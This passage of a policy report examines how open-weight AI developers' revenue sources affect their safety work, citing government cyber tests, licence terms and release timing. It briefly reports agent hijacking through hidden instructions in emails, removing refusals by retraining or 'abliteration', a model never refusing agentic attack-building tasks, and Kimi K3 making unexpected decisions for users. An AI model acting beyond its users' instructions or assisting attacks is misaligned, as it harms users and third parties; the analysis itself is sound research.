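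Open weights also help defenders, who can run a model on their own systems and find flaws before attackers do. Tse and colleagues accept that such work could justify higher thresholds over time. Developers must judge the framework's four dimensions as a whole, without a formula or numerical weights, so two developers could reach opposite decisions from the same results. This gives a developer under commercial pressure considerable room to choose the decision that suits its business.

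Another recommendation is to retest a model after any material change, including a change in training methods. For example, GLM-5.3 has the same underlying model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in its later training, but it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

The framework is advice to developers in general and contains no promise by Z.ai to follow it. It also came out after the August releases, so it could not have governed them. The table compares its main recommendations with Z.ai's record on GLM-5.3.

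| Recommendation | Z.ai's record on GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| Staged or restricted release for yellow-zone models | Gave vetted partners access first, then sold hosted access, then published the weights |
| Simulated tampering, such as harmful retraining, before release | No results on the model card |
| Audits with full access to the weights | Told investors that outside teams had assessed high-risk abilities, but the model card gives no findings |
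| Retesting after a material change | Published new cybersecurity scores |

Z.ai's interim results contain the closest thing to a commitment. The company told investors that it completes safety assessments and "model hardening" before publishing weights, and that outsiders will continue to confirm its risk judgements as its models improve. It did not tie these statements to a threshold at which it would withhold a model.

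### Dangerous-capability results

Z.ai's documentation mostly describes what its models do well. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) opens with results on eight tests of coding, reasoning and work as an autonomous agent, none designed to measure danger. The model card for GLM-5 adds CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known software vulnerabilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found no results from Z.ai on GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards.

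The *GLM-5.3* model card is more informative. It gives the ExploitBench score and a CyberGym score of 84.5%, the highest in its comparison table. On ExploitGym, another test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 tasks within the longer time limit, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai also wrote that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". These scores measure dangerous capabilities, although the card lists them beside coding scores as achievements. It gives no results on biological or chemical weapons, on how often the model refuses harmful requests, or on what happens after someone removes its safeguards.

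Outsiders have to rely on tests of the previous version for evidence on the safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the downloaded weights on government-controlled servers, without Z.ai's service guardrails. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers tried published tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused when it worked as an agent on ten tasks that involved building attacks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. It was better than other open-weight models at resisting agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email or document take over the model.

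CAISI tested the US models as the public receives them, with their developers' filters running, so some of the gap on biology questions may come from those filters rather than from differences in training. The test is still a fair guide to the risk from downloaded copies, though it probably understates that risk because CAISI did not try to remove the safeguards by retraining.

### Safety in the weights or on the server

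Hosting revenue does not yet cover Z.ai's costs. The API business made a gross profit of 203 million yuan in the first half of 2026, less than a tenth of the company's research and development spending. Z.ai lost 2.07 billion yuan overall, and its cash grew only because it sold shares and took out bank loans. Investors and lenders therefore pay for much of its work, including safety, and hosting revenue matters more for the incentives it creates than for the funding it provides.

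Several of the measures Z.ai has described work only when the model runs on servers it controls. It restricts the most sensitive hacking functions to verified researchers, and it has used attempted jailbreaks to improve the system that reviews requests. The restrictions became much less effective on 25 August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3, and Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control what people did with the weights after that. "Model hardening" may refer to protection built into the weights, but the company has not published enough to show how well it works.

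CAISI's results suggest that some safety training reaches the weights, and that it may follow what customers want. A company that runs GLM as an agent would suffer directly if someone hijacked it, and resistance to hijacking was one of the model's better results. The same company would bear little of the harm if a stranger used the model to plan a biological attack, and the model was weaker there. This fits the economic argument that buyers pay for protection against their own losses. However, the evidence covers only one model, and its resistance to hijacking could be a by-product of training a more reliable agent.

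Some of Z.ai's safety work also helps people who never use its servers. By the end of June, the company and its partners had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and it offers free security checks to volunteers who maintain open-source software. Fixing those flaws makes downloaded copies of its models less useful to attackers, and the work also advertises a skill that Z.ai wants to sell.

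On this evidence, hosting revenue mainly encourages developers to add safeguards on the server, and to improve the weights where paying customers benefit. A more direct test would send the same harmful requests to Z.ai's API and to the downloaded model. CAISI has sent such requests only to the downloaded model.

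## Licence fees and revenue sharing with cloud companies

A developer that earns its money by running its model on its own servers loses income whenever a customer chooses another host. Some developers have responded by changing the licence so that a large company must sign a contract before it can sell access to the model. Individuals, researchers and small companies still get the weights for free. The developer can ask for a share of the large company's sales, which brings in money without the developer having to buy more computers.

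### The Kimi K3 licence

Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 under its own licence, which generally lets anyone run, modify and sell copies at no charge. The main restriction applies to what Moonshot AI calls "Model as a Service", which means letting outsiders run or fine-tune a model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. A company needs a separate agreement if it or an affiliate operates such a business and the group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve consecutive months.

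The threshold applies to all of the group's revenue, although TMTPost describes it as covering only revenue from hosting. A cloud company that expects to earn $50,000 from K3 therefore needs an agreement if its other services already bring in $20 million. It must sign before using K3 or a fine-tuned version commercially. The licence sets no fee, so the parties have to negotiate one.

Companies that build K3 into a feature of their own product, or only relay requests to another host, do not count as hosts. Internal use is exempt, so an accountancy firm with billions in revenue can run K3 for its staff without paying. Customers who use the model through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners" are exempt too.

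A second rule requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display the name "Kimi K3". The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) traces this rule to the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2, which did not require hosts to sign anything. The technology blog Interconnected calls the new $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

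### How other licences compare

The Chinese developer MiniMax uses the same $20 million figure for its M3 model but measures it differently, according to TMTPost. Meta and the French company Mistral wrote restrictive licences earlier. The table uses two from 2024, Meta's terms for Llama 3.1 and the non-production licence that Mistral introduced with its coding model Codestral.

| Licence | Trigger for a separate agreement | Likely payer | Terms that bear on safety |
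|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Selling hosted models, with group revenue above $20 million in twelve months | Cloud and hosting companies | Users must obey the law |
| MiniMax M3 | More than $20 million a year from the related product or service | Companies with a successful product built on M3 | Smaller commercial users must send MiniMax a one-time notice |
| Llama 3.1 | More than 700 million monthly users when the model came out | Meta's largest rivals, if Meta agrees to license them | Users must follow a policy that bans uses such as weapons development |
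| Mistral non-production | Any commercial or production use | Businesses of any size | Free use covers only testing, research and evaluation |

Mistral's terms apply to the most potential paying customers, but they discourage the wide adoption that developers usually want from an open release. Meta's threshold is so high that it mainly keeps a few competitors from using Llama freely and probably raises little money. Commercial restrictions can also disqualify a developer from the exemptions that some laws give to open-source models.

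Meta's list of banned uses is the most explicit safety term in the table. It gives Meta grounds to end a user's licence, but the user would still have the weights. MiniMax could use the notices it receives to identify M3's commercial users and warn them about a flaw, though TMTPost does not report that it does this.

### The talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google

The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, a Reuters story from 26 August 2026, reports that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on those companies' clouds. Reuters cited three unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the talks were at an early stage. Moonshot did not respond to questions about the deals, and the cloud companies declined to comment. TMTPost notes that 30% would exceed the 20% the industry had generally regarded as the ceiling, and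 that Moonshot would have to negotiate for this share because the licence does not guarantee it.

Moonshot already had smaller deals. Reuters' sources mentioned agreements with some smaller cloud platforms. The Chinese IT company Chinasoft International announced a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot in July but did not disclose the split. Alibaba, a Moonshot investor, is seeking similar payments from major users of its own new model.

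K3 was also on sale through Microsoft before Reuters reported the talks. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that the hosting company Fireworks offered the model on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models. On 5 November, Microsoft (2026) added a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at $2.30 per million input tokens and $11.50 per million output tokens. Its announcement lists Moonshot among Foundry's model providers and Fireworks separately as a source of further models. This suggests that Microsoft now deals with Moonshot directly, but the announcement does not mention a revenue share. No signed deal with Amazon or Google has become public.

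Moonshot's revenue has grown quickly but is still small compared with the money it has raised. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, was above $100 million in early March. TMTPost reports that it passed $300 million in mid-June and that more than 70% of revenue came from the API. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May and more than $3.5 billion in July. Together, these rounds were about eighteen times its annual recurring revenue in June, so it could pay for safety work whether or not the cloud companies sign.

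Moonshot is also preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong. TMTPost argues that a deal with the large cloud companies would help persuade investors that Moonshot's revenue can last. If so, the company has a reason to get K3 onto as many platforms as possible before the listing, and demanding safety terms from the hosts could delay that.

The deals also carry political risk. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot in July of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, and that the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from such copying. Interconnected points out that US officials may struggle to stop companies from downloading free weights, which courts could treat as information, but can block a contract with Moonshot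 because it is plainly a business transaction. A government could in principle use the same power to demand safety measures, but the July accusations were about intellectual property and chips.

### Counting usage inside large contracts

Reuters' sources said the talks had not settled how to split the revenue, who gets access to data, or how to audit the number of tokens. According to TMTPost, these issues are harder to settle with Amazon or Microsoft than with a small host. A company such as Together AI mostly sells tokens one model at a time, so K3's sales are fairly easy to identify. The large cloud companies sell annual contracts that combine many services, with discounts and reserved computing capacity, and K3 may be one item in a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

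Moonshot's payment can depend heavily on how the cloud company accounts for discounts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a customer signs a $10 million contract for storage, databases and AI, and uses K3 worth $1 million at list prices. A 30% share of that list value would give Moonshot $300,000. If the whole contract carries a 20% discount and the share applies to discounted prices, Moonshot receives $240,000. If the cloud company assigns $500,000 of the discount to K3, more than its proportional part, the payment falls to $150,000, although the customer's total is unchanged.

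Reserved capacity makes it even harder, because a customer who rents machines by the month pays for them even when they process no tokens. Moonshot also needs to check the figures, while the cloud company has to protect its customers' data. An auditor could settle the payment using token counts, without seeing any prompts. That would protect privacy, but Moonshot would learn almost nothing about misuse, because token counts don't show whether a customer was generating malware or drafting legal documents.

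### What a revenue share rewards

Revenue sharing raises a developer's capture share. If Moonshot handled 20% of K3's paid usage itself and received 30% of the revenue from the rest, it would capture 44% of the total, compared with 20% under a fully permissive licence. In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, that increase would lead a developer that bears 30% of the harm and whose customers pay for safety to raise its safety spending from $12.7 million to $15.3 million.

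Revenue sharing could also change what the developer spends that money on. Guardrails on Moonshot's servers would still help only its own service, but the company would receive part of the extra revenue that safer weights earn at every paying host. Licence income therefore gives a developer a stronger reason than hosting income does to put safety into the weights, where it also reaches people who download the model for free. This incentive depends on customers wanting safer models. And because the developer receives a percentage of sales, it would lose money if its hosts turned away suspicious customers.

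Early prices for K3 are consistent with hosts having to pay Moonshot. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven hosts offering K3 on OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A host that owes Moonshot 30% of its sales has less room to undercut that price. But computing power was scarce at the time, which would also have kept prices up, and these hosts' terms are unknown.

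### Safety duties for hosts

Moonshot cannot recall K3's weights after release, but contracts with the companies that host the model could solve part of this problem. Moonshot could require a host to monitor for abuse, report serious incidents and install corrected versions, and could end the agreement if the host refused. This would matter more for K3 than for a small model because most users will depend on a host. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on systems with at least 64 AI chips.

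The public licence contains none of these duties. Its only rule of conduct is that users comply with the law, and it does not define the requirements for becoming a "certified inference partner". The separate agreements are private, and the disputes Reuters described concern money and data. No known revenue-sharing contract for an open-weight model requires monitoring, incident reports or updates. The closest public example is Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3, which requires the largest hosts to pass a security review before they start but sets no known duties after that.

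There is some evidence that hosts don't copy the developer's protections on their own. In a small independent audit, Agarwal (2026, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*) tested K3 on Moonshot's servers, where a filter was active, and the official weights at another host without one. The comparison can't show how much the filter matters, because reasoning mode was on in the test on Moonshot's servers and off in the other. It is also unclear whether the other host had an agreement with Moonshot. But two weeks after release, customers could use the same model with or without the filter.

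Even a strict contract would leave gaps, because a criminal group with enough computing power could run K3 privately and ignore the licence, and hosts below the threshold don't need an agreement. The contract's duties would mostly prevent misuse by people who rent access from a large company because they can't run the model themselves.

### What cloud platforms check

A cloud platform can also screen a model before offering it to customers. When Microsoft added DeepSeek-R1 to Foundry in January 2025, it said the model had gone through red teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), automated safety evaluations and security reviews. Microsoft did not publish detailed results, so outsiders could not tell which problems the tests had found or what would have led the company to reject the model.

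Microsoft's announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro does not mention safety checks. Microsoft advises customers to try the model on their own tasks and compare quality, reliability and cost. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a listing on its model platform, describes K3 as ready for commercial use and adds that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it. Both companies may have run tests without mentioning them. But a business customer learns little from these descriptions about whether K3 is safe, and could easily take the listing itself as a sign of approval.

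Cloud platforms have reason to be careful, since a security failure could damage their relationship with customers who buy much more than AI. But those customers mostly want protection for their own data and systems, so the platforms have less reason to check whether a model helps someone attack a third party.

### The wait before K3's weights

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 through its apps and API on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company explained that it was working with hosts and open-source maintainers to "align technical details" and make the rollout reliable. It did not mention safety testing as a reason for releasing the weights later.

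The technical explanation is plausible. K3 uses a new attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates pieces of text to each other) that does not work well with the usual method of storing and reusing earlier calculations. Moonshot wrote new code for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and planned to release it with the weights. Without that code, K3 would probably have been slower and more expensive for other hosts to run.

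The wait also made Moonshot the only seller for eleven days, although it could not take full advantage of them. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand exceeded the company's computing capacity and that it stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launch. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights would "unlock" other companies' capacity. Once Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscriptions, each further day of waiting may have sent customers to rival models, so the delay was less clearly profitable than Z.ai's later wait with GLM-5.3.

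Two other commercial benefits of the gap are easier to see. Hosts above the revenue threshold needed an agreement before they could sell K3, and seven were ready on release day, which suggests that Moonshot used the time to sign some of them. The gap also brought publicity. Before the release, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page had a countdown clock and a sign-up form for an email alert when the weights arrived.

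Moonshot's own documents show little sign of safety work during the wait. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, reports results on 45 benchmarks of reasoning, coding, office work and vision, but none measures how K3 responds to harmful requests or what happens when someone removes its safeguards. One in-house coding benchmark includes tasks related to cybersecurity and safety. The card reports how often competing models refused one of this benchmark's tasks or passed it to a weaker model, to put their scores in context. Claude Fable 5 did so on 14 of 80 tasks. The card gives no equivalent figure for K3.

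Moonshot admits one behavioural risk in the launch announcement. K3 can be excessively proactive and may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are unclear. Moonshot recommends that customers who need firm limits write stricter instructions. The company deserves credit for the warning, but its advice leaves customers to manage a problem that it attributes to its own training.

### Government tests of K3

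Outsiders made better use of the time. On 23 July, four days before the weights came out, the British AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on two tasks: building working attacks from known flaws and breaking into a simulated company network.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
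|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to run any code on the target, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes estimate that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and they conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise easily detected behaviour, so real targets would be harder. The institutes had also switched off the US models' service guardrails, which members of the public cannot do. The comparison is therefore a fair test of ability, but weaker evidence of which model an ordinary attacker could use more easily.

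K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes tested the model before its weights were public, so tampering with a downloaded copy did not cause the weakness. They describe their findings as preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run. They reported no tests on biology or on versions retrained for harm.

The results do not show that Moonshot should have kept K3's weights private. K3 was well behind the strongest closed models and only moderately ahead of GLM-5.2, which was already available to download. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 a month later, but that model scored far higher than K3 on ExploitBench by Z.ai's own measurement. Moonshot could reasonably have judged that K3 needed less caution.

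Moonshot has not published any such judgement. It set the release date before the institutes reported and kept to it without announcing any change to the safeguards. The staged release gave outside testers a chance to warn of a serious danger while Moonshot could still act, but there is no public evidence that Moonshot staged the release for that purpose or had decided what result would make it wait longer.

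## Enterprise contracts and private deployment

A cloud company must negotiate with Moonshot AI before selling access to Kimi K3. A bank usually doesn't need permission to run an open-weight model for its own staff, but banks, manufacturers and government agencies still pay developers for services related to the models. Developers can most easily charge for the safety measures that these customers request. IBM, the French company Mistral AI and the US start-up Reflection AI sell to such customers, but they differ widely in what they test and publish.

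### What buyers get when the weights are free

Much of the money is spent on installation. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, so a customer that wants a private copy needs a large set of AI chips and engineers to keep them running. The private copy keeps the customer's data on its own machines. Erika Bahr, who runs the AI company Daxe, explains in Built In's *Mistral AI* that this matters most to banks and hospitals, which need to verify where their data goes.

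Customers also pay to adapt the model. TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises interviews from a technology talk show, reports that Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, sees demand from companies that find closed models effective but too expensive, and from companies with specialised data that no closed model has trained on. Mistral sells customisation through Forge, which gives customers the training environment Mistral used for Large 4.

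Some customers buy commercial models from developers that also release open ones. Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, an entry in a software directory, lists Ministral and Medium 3.5 as commercial models alongside Mistral's open ones. Mistral's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) apply to products that customers obtain through cloud companies and resellers. A customer that receives weights under these terms must keep them confidential, report any leak immediately, and destroy its copies within seven days of the contract's end. Mistral watermarks each copy to make it traceable.

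Mistral wrote these rules to protect a product, but they also make the weights harder for criminals to obtain. Mistral has no comparable control over people who download its open models.

### Safety work that buyers request

Buyers mostly ask for protection against losses they would bear themselves. A company that publishes AI-generated text could face a copyright claim, so it wants the developer to agree to cover the cost (an indemnity). IBM offered indemnity with Granite, its family of open models, when it put them on general sale through its watsonx platform, according to the title of Futurum Group's *IBM Granite GAI watsonx goes GA with Indemnity Protection*. Mistral's terms cover claims that its products infringe someone's intellectual property, but exclude claims that arise from a customer's own modifications. This is a large gap for a customer paying to customise the model.

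An indemnity gives the developer a reason to know what is in its training data, because it could have to pay claims over any infringing document. Customers want the same information for their lawyers and regulators. Documenting training data is therefore one of the safety practices that enterprise revenue supports most directly.

Large buyers also expect certificates from independent auditors. Mistral has three for information security and privacy (SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701), according to the same directory entry. Legal reviews can be done without examining the model itself. The consultancy Gosign checked Mistral Large against the German law that punishes doctors, lawyers and other professionals for revealing secrets. It examined the chain of contracts behind each way of buying the model, because the model's legal status can depend on where a customer buys it. This kind of review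 protects confidential data, but a model with no safety training could pass it.

A few commercial buyers and hosts pay to find out how models behave. The cloud company Ubicloud commissioned *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) from a security firm, Superagent. The closed model Claude Opus 4.8 did better than all three open-weight models, and its safeguards held up much better against automated attacks. Ubicloud published the result even though it was unfavorable to the open models. However, a host paid for this study, after the developers had released the weights.

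### Risks that fall on other people

Like the travel agency in Tsoy's example, a bank has almost no commercial reason to pay for tests of biological risk. Its incentives on loss of control are mixed. An AI agent that ignores its instructions might delete the bank's records, so the bank has a reason to pay for monitoring and reliability tests. It has much less reason to fund research into whether a future model could escape human control entirely.

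Contracts can further weaken the developer's incentive to invest in safety. Mistral's terms generally cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with exceptions such as death or injury caused by negligence. Suppose a customer pays $500,000 a year and loses $20 million when an agent fails. Under the cap, Mistral would owe at most $500,000, or 2.5% of the loss. In the earlier illustration, a developer that bears 2.5% of the harm spends nothing on safety, even if its customers pay for safety and it captures 90% of the revenue. A real developer would also worry about damage to its reputation, which a contract can't limit.

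The customer also agrees to cover Mistral's costs if a third party sues over a product the customer built with the model, and may not run vulnerability or penetration tests on what it has bought. Mistral probably wants to protect its systems and trade secrets, but the ban also discourages checks by the organisations with the most direct interest in them. People who download an open model under its public licence do not sign these terms.

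Government agencies are a partial exception to this because they are accountable for harm to the public. A health or defence ministry could make a biological test a condition of its contract. But agencies also buy AI for ordinary office work or to gain an advantage over an adversary, and an agency that wants a more capable cyber tool may prefer one with fewer restrictions.

Private installation could give developers a reason to make their weights safer. Mistral has no access to its customers' machines or data, so it cannot watch for misuse. Customers may also switch off its output filters if they accept responsibility for the results. The remaining options are to ship guardrail software or to make the weights safer. Customisation strengthens the case for safer weights, because even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can damage a model's safeguards. A company that pays to adapt a model would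 benefit from safeguards that survive retraining, and so would everyone exposed to misuse of downloaded copies.

### IBM

IBM's annual revenue exceeds $60 billion, most of it from software, consulting and computer hardware. It can afford to give away its Granite models if they help to sell its other products and services.

Slides that IBM (2026) presented in Japan describe the documentation it published for the first Granite models, which it launched in September 2023. It covers:

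- the sources of the training data, and how IBM cleared and processed them
- the training method, computing power, energy use and carbon emissions
- the evaluations, the risks of social harm and the rules for acceptable use

The training data included scientific text, code, legal opinions and public financial reports, which suited the businesses IBM hoped would buy the models. IBM has since built a system that tracks the origin and licence terms of more than 2.7 petabytes of training data.

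IBM also describes itself as the first major open-source AI developer to earn certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. According to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, the certificate covers the Granite AI Management System. Certification means an auditor has confirmed that the company has policies and procedures for handling risk. It does not measure how easily someone could misuse a particular model.

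TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* reports that IBM cryptographically signs the Granite 4.0 models. Customers can use the signature to check that nobody has altered the file since IBM released it. Signing protects companies that want an authentic copy, but it doesn't stop someone from retraining one.

Some of the work is useful well beyond IBM's customers. IBM publishes the Granite Guardian models, which screen for harmful content, and ARES, a red-teaming toolkit. Anyone can use these with other developers' models, although attackers can leave them out.

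IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* calls transparency one of Granite's original selling points and presents the certificate and outside reviews as support for "the sales pitch". This is unusually direct evidence that a developer adopts safety practices because buyers value them. However, it comes from marketing material and does not show how much IBM spent or what it would have done without those buyers.

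### Mistral

Mistral offers free weights alongside hosted access, business software, customisation and computing infrastructure, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*. *Timeline of Mistral AI* reports that investors valued the company at over $2 billion in December 2023, eight months after its founding, and that Microsoft agreed a multi-year partnership two months later. *海外开源模型重新提速* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet InfoQ, reports that chief executive Arthur Mensch said in September that much of Mistral's latest funding would go towards computing power for training, which he expected to grow about twentyfold.

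Mistral advertises to public agencies, and the Future of Life Institute names it among the companies actively seeking defence partnerships. Booz Allen, a consulting firm and large US government contractor, has tested Mistral's Large 4 on its own benchmark for finding security flaws in source code. In a statement that Mistral published, Booz Allen praised the model's detection rate, cost and suitability for clients with strict data rules. Booz Allen was testing the model's usefulness to its clients, and did not discuss in the statement what an attacker could do with the same ability.

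Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Mistral classifies the earlier Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", which is outside that stricter category, and offers a documentation file for it on its legal site. In its July 2026 index, which used evidence up to early June, the Future of Life Institute gave Mistral the lowest grade of nine companies and was still urging it to publish a full safety framework. Mistral has also disclosed less than IBM about its data. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a page on NVIDIA's model platform, lists Large 3's training and testing data as undisclosed.

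Mistral was more careful with Large 4. It opened hosted access on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. Until then, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities were to test a version with less moderation and stronger hacking abilities. That version was a sensible choice for red teaming because it was probably closer than the public service to what a skilled user could make from the downloaded weights.

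Mistral released the weights for Large 4 on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). By then it had trained the model for three more weeks, raising its score on a test of command-line work from 28% to 41%, so outside testers who had started with the preview were not testing quite the same model that the public received. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after a change like this, and Mistral repeated at least one safety measurement.

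That measurement was the share of malicious cyber requests the model refused, which rose from 95% in the preview to 96.6% in the final version. Mistral puts Kimi K3 at 94% and GLM-5.3 at 87% on the same prompts, which it drew from three public tests. The result is encouraging for companies that run the model as released, but much less informative about downloaded copies, which users can retrain to comply. It also doesn't show how the model handles biology.

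Mistral's customers want the model to accept some requests that look dangerous. Mistral points out that leading closed models score near zero on a test that involves reproducing a real software flaw before patching it, because they refuse the task. The Large 4 preview scored 82%. Attackers can use the same skill, as with GLM-5.3. Mistral is trying to train the model to tell defensive requests from malicious ones, which is useful safety work that its customers have a reason to fund.

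Like Z.ai and Moonshot AI, Mistral was the only seller of its model during its wait, which lasted 23 days before it released the weights, and it used the time to improve the product. It had announced the release month before the outside tests were complete, and it did not say what test result would have made it withhold the weights.

### Reflection AI

Reflection began in 2024 with a plan to build coding agents on other companies' open models. According to InfoQ, its founders decided to train their own after DeepSeek-V3 came out and no Western developer produced an equivalent. The company raised $2 billion in 2025, and its investors include Nvidia.

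Laskin expects to earn little from the model itself. Reflection wants to sell everything around it, including computing power, software for agents and installation inside companies, and may eventually own data centres. Laskin describes potential revenue as the intelligence the model delivers for its computing cost, multiplied by the scale of computing power and by the trust of businesses. In theory, a serious safety failure would therefore damage the whole business by reducing trust. But customers may trust a supplier for its reliable service and data security without considering the risks to anyone else.

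Investors' money currently covers Reflection's costs. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that renting computing power from SpaceX costs Reflection roughly $150 million a month, on top of a $1 billion deal with the cloud company Nebius. The SpaceX rental alone would use up $2 billion in a little over 13 months. Reflection has since raised more, but it needs large customers soon, which pressures it to release models quickly.

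Reflection unveiled its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights that month, although the final red teaming was still under way. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that the weights appeared on 16 October, a day after Meta released a larger open model. Deutscher (2026) adds in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that the release included the methods Reflection used in the later stages of training. The red teaming could still have led to last-minute changes, but eleven days left little time to find a serious problem, fix it and test again.

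The company's job adverts describe more ambitious work. B Capital's *Member of Technical Staff*, a Reflection listing on the investor's job board, describes a role that includes testing how much the models help people with real tasks, including through studies in biology laboratories. The role also involves making safeguards resistant to harmful fine-tuning and to "abliteration", a way of editing the weights to remove refusals. Reflection's *Member of Technical Staff*, another advert, requires the safety lead to confirm that every release meets the company's risk thresholds. These adverts show what Reflection intends to do, but they don't establish that it completed this work for Beam.

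If Reflection follows through, it will pay for the tests that enterprise customers have little reason to request. Investors' money makes that possible, and the founders' beliefs may explain the choice. Both founders told interviewers that sufficiently capable models should be released more cautiously. Laskin also argues that hundreds of thousands of outside researchers can find flaws that a closed laboratory would miss, and that argument could become a reason to do less testing in-house.

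### Why IBM and Mistral disclose different amounts

IBM and Mistral both sell to businesses that want control over their AI. IBM submitted its own report for a 2025 transparency index, but Mistral did not, so the index team at Stanford CRFM (2025), a university research centre, prepared one for it. The table compares the two companies with Reflection.

| | IBM | Mistral | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
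| Main source of money | A large established business | Customers and investors | Investors |
| Main appeal to buyers | Documentation and low running costs | European control and strong performance | A US-made model and the infrastructure to run it |
| Recent open model | Granite 4.0, in sizes that include 3 and 7 billion parameters | Large 4, about 1 trillion parameters | Beam, 501 billion parameters |
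| Prominent safety work | Data records, ISO 42001 certification, guard models | Outside red teaming and cyber refusal tests | Red teaming, with plans for laboratory studies |

Company size explains some of the difference, since IBM has more staff to write documents and a larger business to lose in a scandal. But documentation costs little compared with training, and Mistral, which trained Large 4 on 3,800 advanced NVIDIA chips, could afford to list its data sources. Reflection has only about 230 employees, but it is recruiting for studies that would cost far more than a list of data sources.

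Customer regulation does not clearly distinguish the two companies either, since both sell to banks and public agencies. But their buyers may have different worries. Mistral argues that European companies should not depend on a foreign supplier that might cut them off, and it can address that concern with data centres in Europe and contracts under European law. Few competitors can offer this along with a model as large as Large 4, so Mistral may lose few sales by keeping its training data secret.

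The influence of brand is harder to judge because brand partly results from the funding model. IBM advertises transparency because it expects buyers to pay for it, just as Mistral advertises independence from US and Chinese suppliers. The views of a company's leaders probably matter too. Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, has publicly disputed warnings about losing control of superintelligent AI and prefers to focus on monitoring agents and on security engineering. His views could explain limited work on loss of control, but not a decision to keep training data secret.

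Competition at the frontier explains the secrecy better. IBM sells small, efficient models and loses little if a rival learns how it made them. Mistral has more reason to keep its data and methods secret because it is trying to catch up with the best Chinese developers. In September, an interviewer asked Mensch whether Mistral had been left behind. Reflection is a partial counterexample because it competes in the same market but published some of its training methods. However, FutureSearch reports that Reflection's model, Beam, ranked eleventh of twelve open-weight models on a general index, so Reflection had less of a lead to protect and more need for attention.

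IBM's better documentation is weak evidence that it would spend more than Mistral on protecting third parties if it built a model of the same size. IBM's smaller Granite models are less likely to give an attacker a new ability, so IBM can publish a great deal without facing a difficult decision about release. Mistral and Reflection build models for which expensive dangerous-capability tests matter more, and they face stronger competitive pressure to release on schedule.

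A large customer could help explain why Mistral has not provided data documentation by making it a condition of a contract. If Mistral then supplied it, the more likely reason would be that few customers had asked for it. If Mistral gave up the sale, it would more likely be protecting its methods from competitors. A similar condition for biological testing would show whether customer contracts can fund safety work that mainly benefits other people.

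## Open models paid for by another business

IBM can give Granite away because it earns its money from software and consulting. NVIDIA, Alibaba, Meta, Google and OpenAI also publish open-weight models, and each earns much more from other business. None of these companies needs its open models to be profitable, so the low price of hosting matters less to them than to Z.ai or Moonshot AI. But an open model's budget, including safety spending, depends on how much executives think the model helps the main business.

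### How a free model raises other sales

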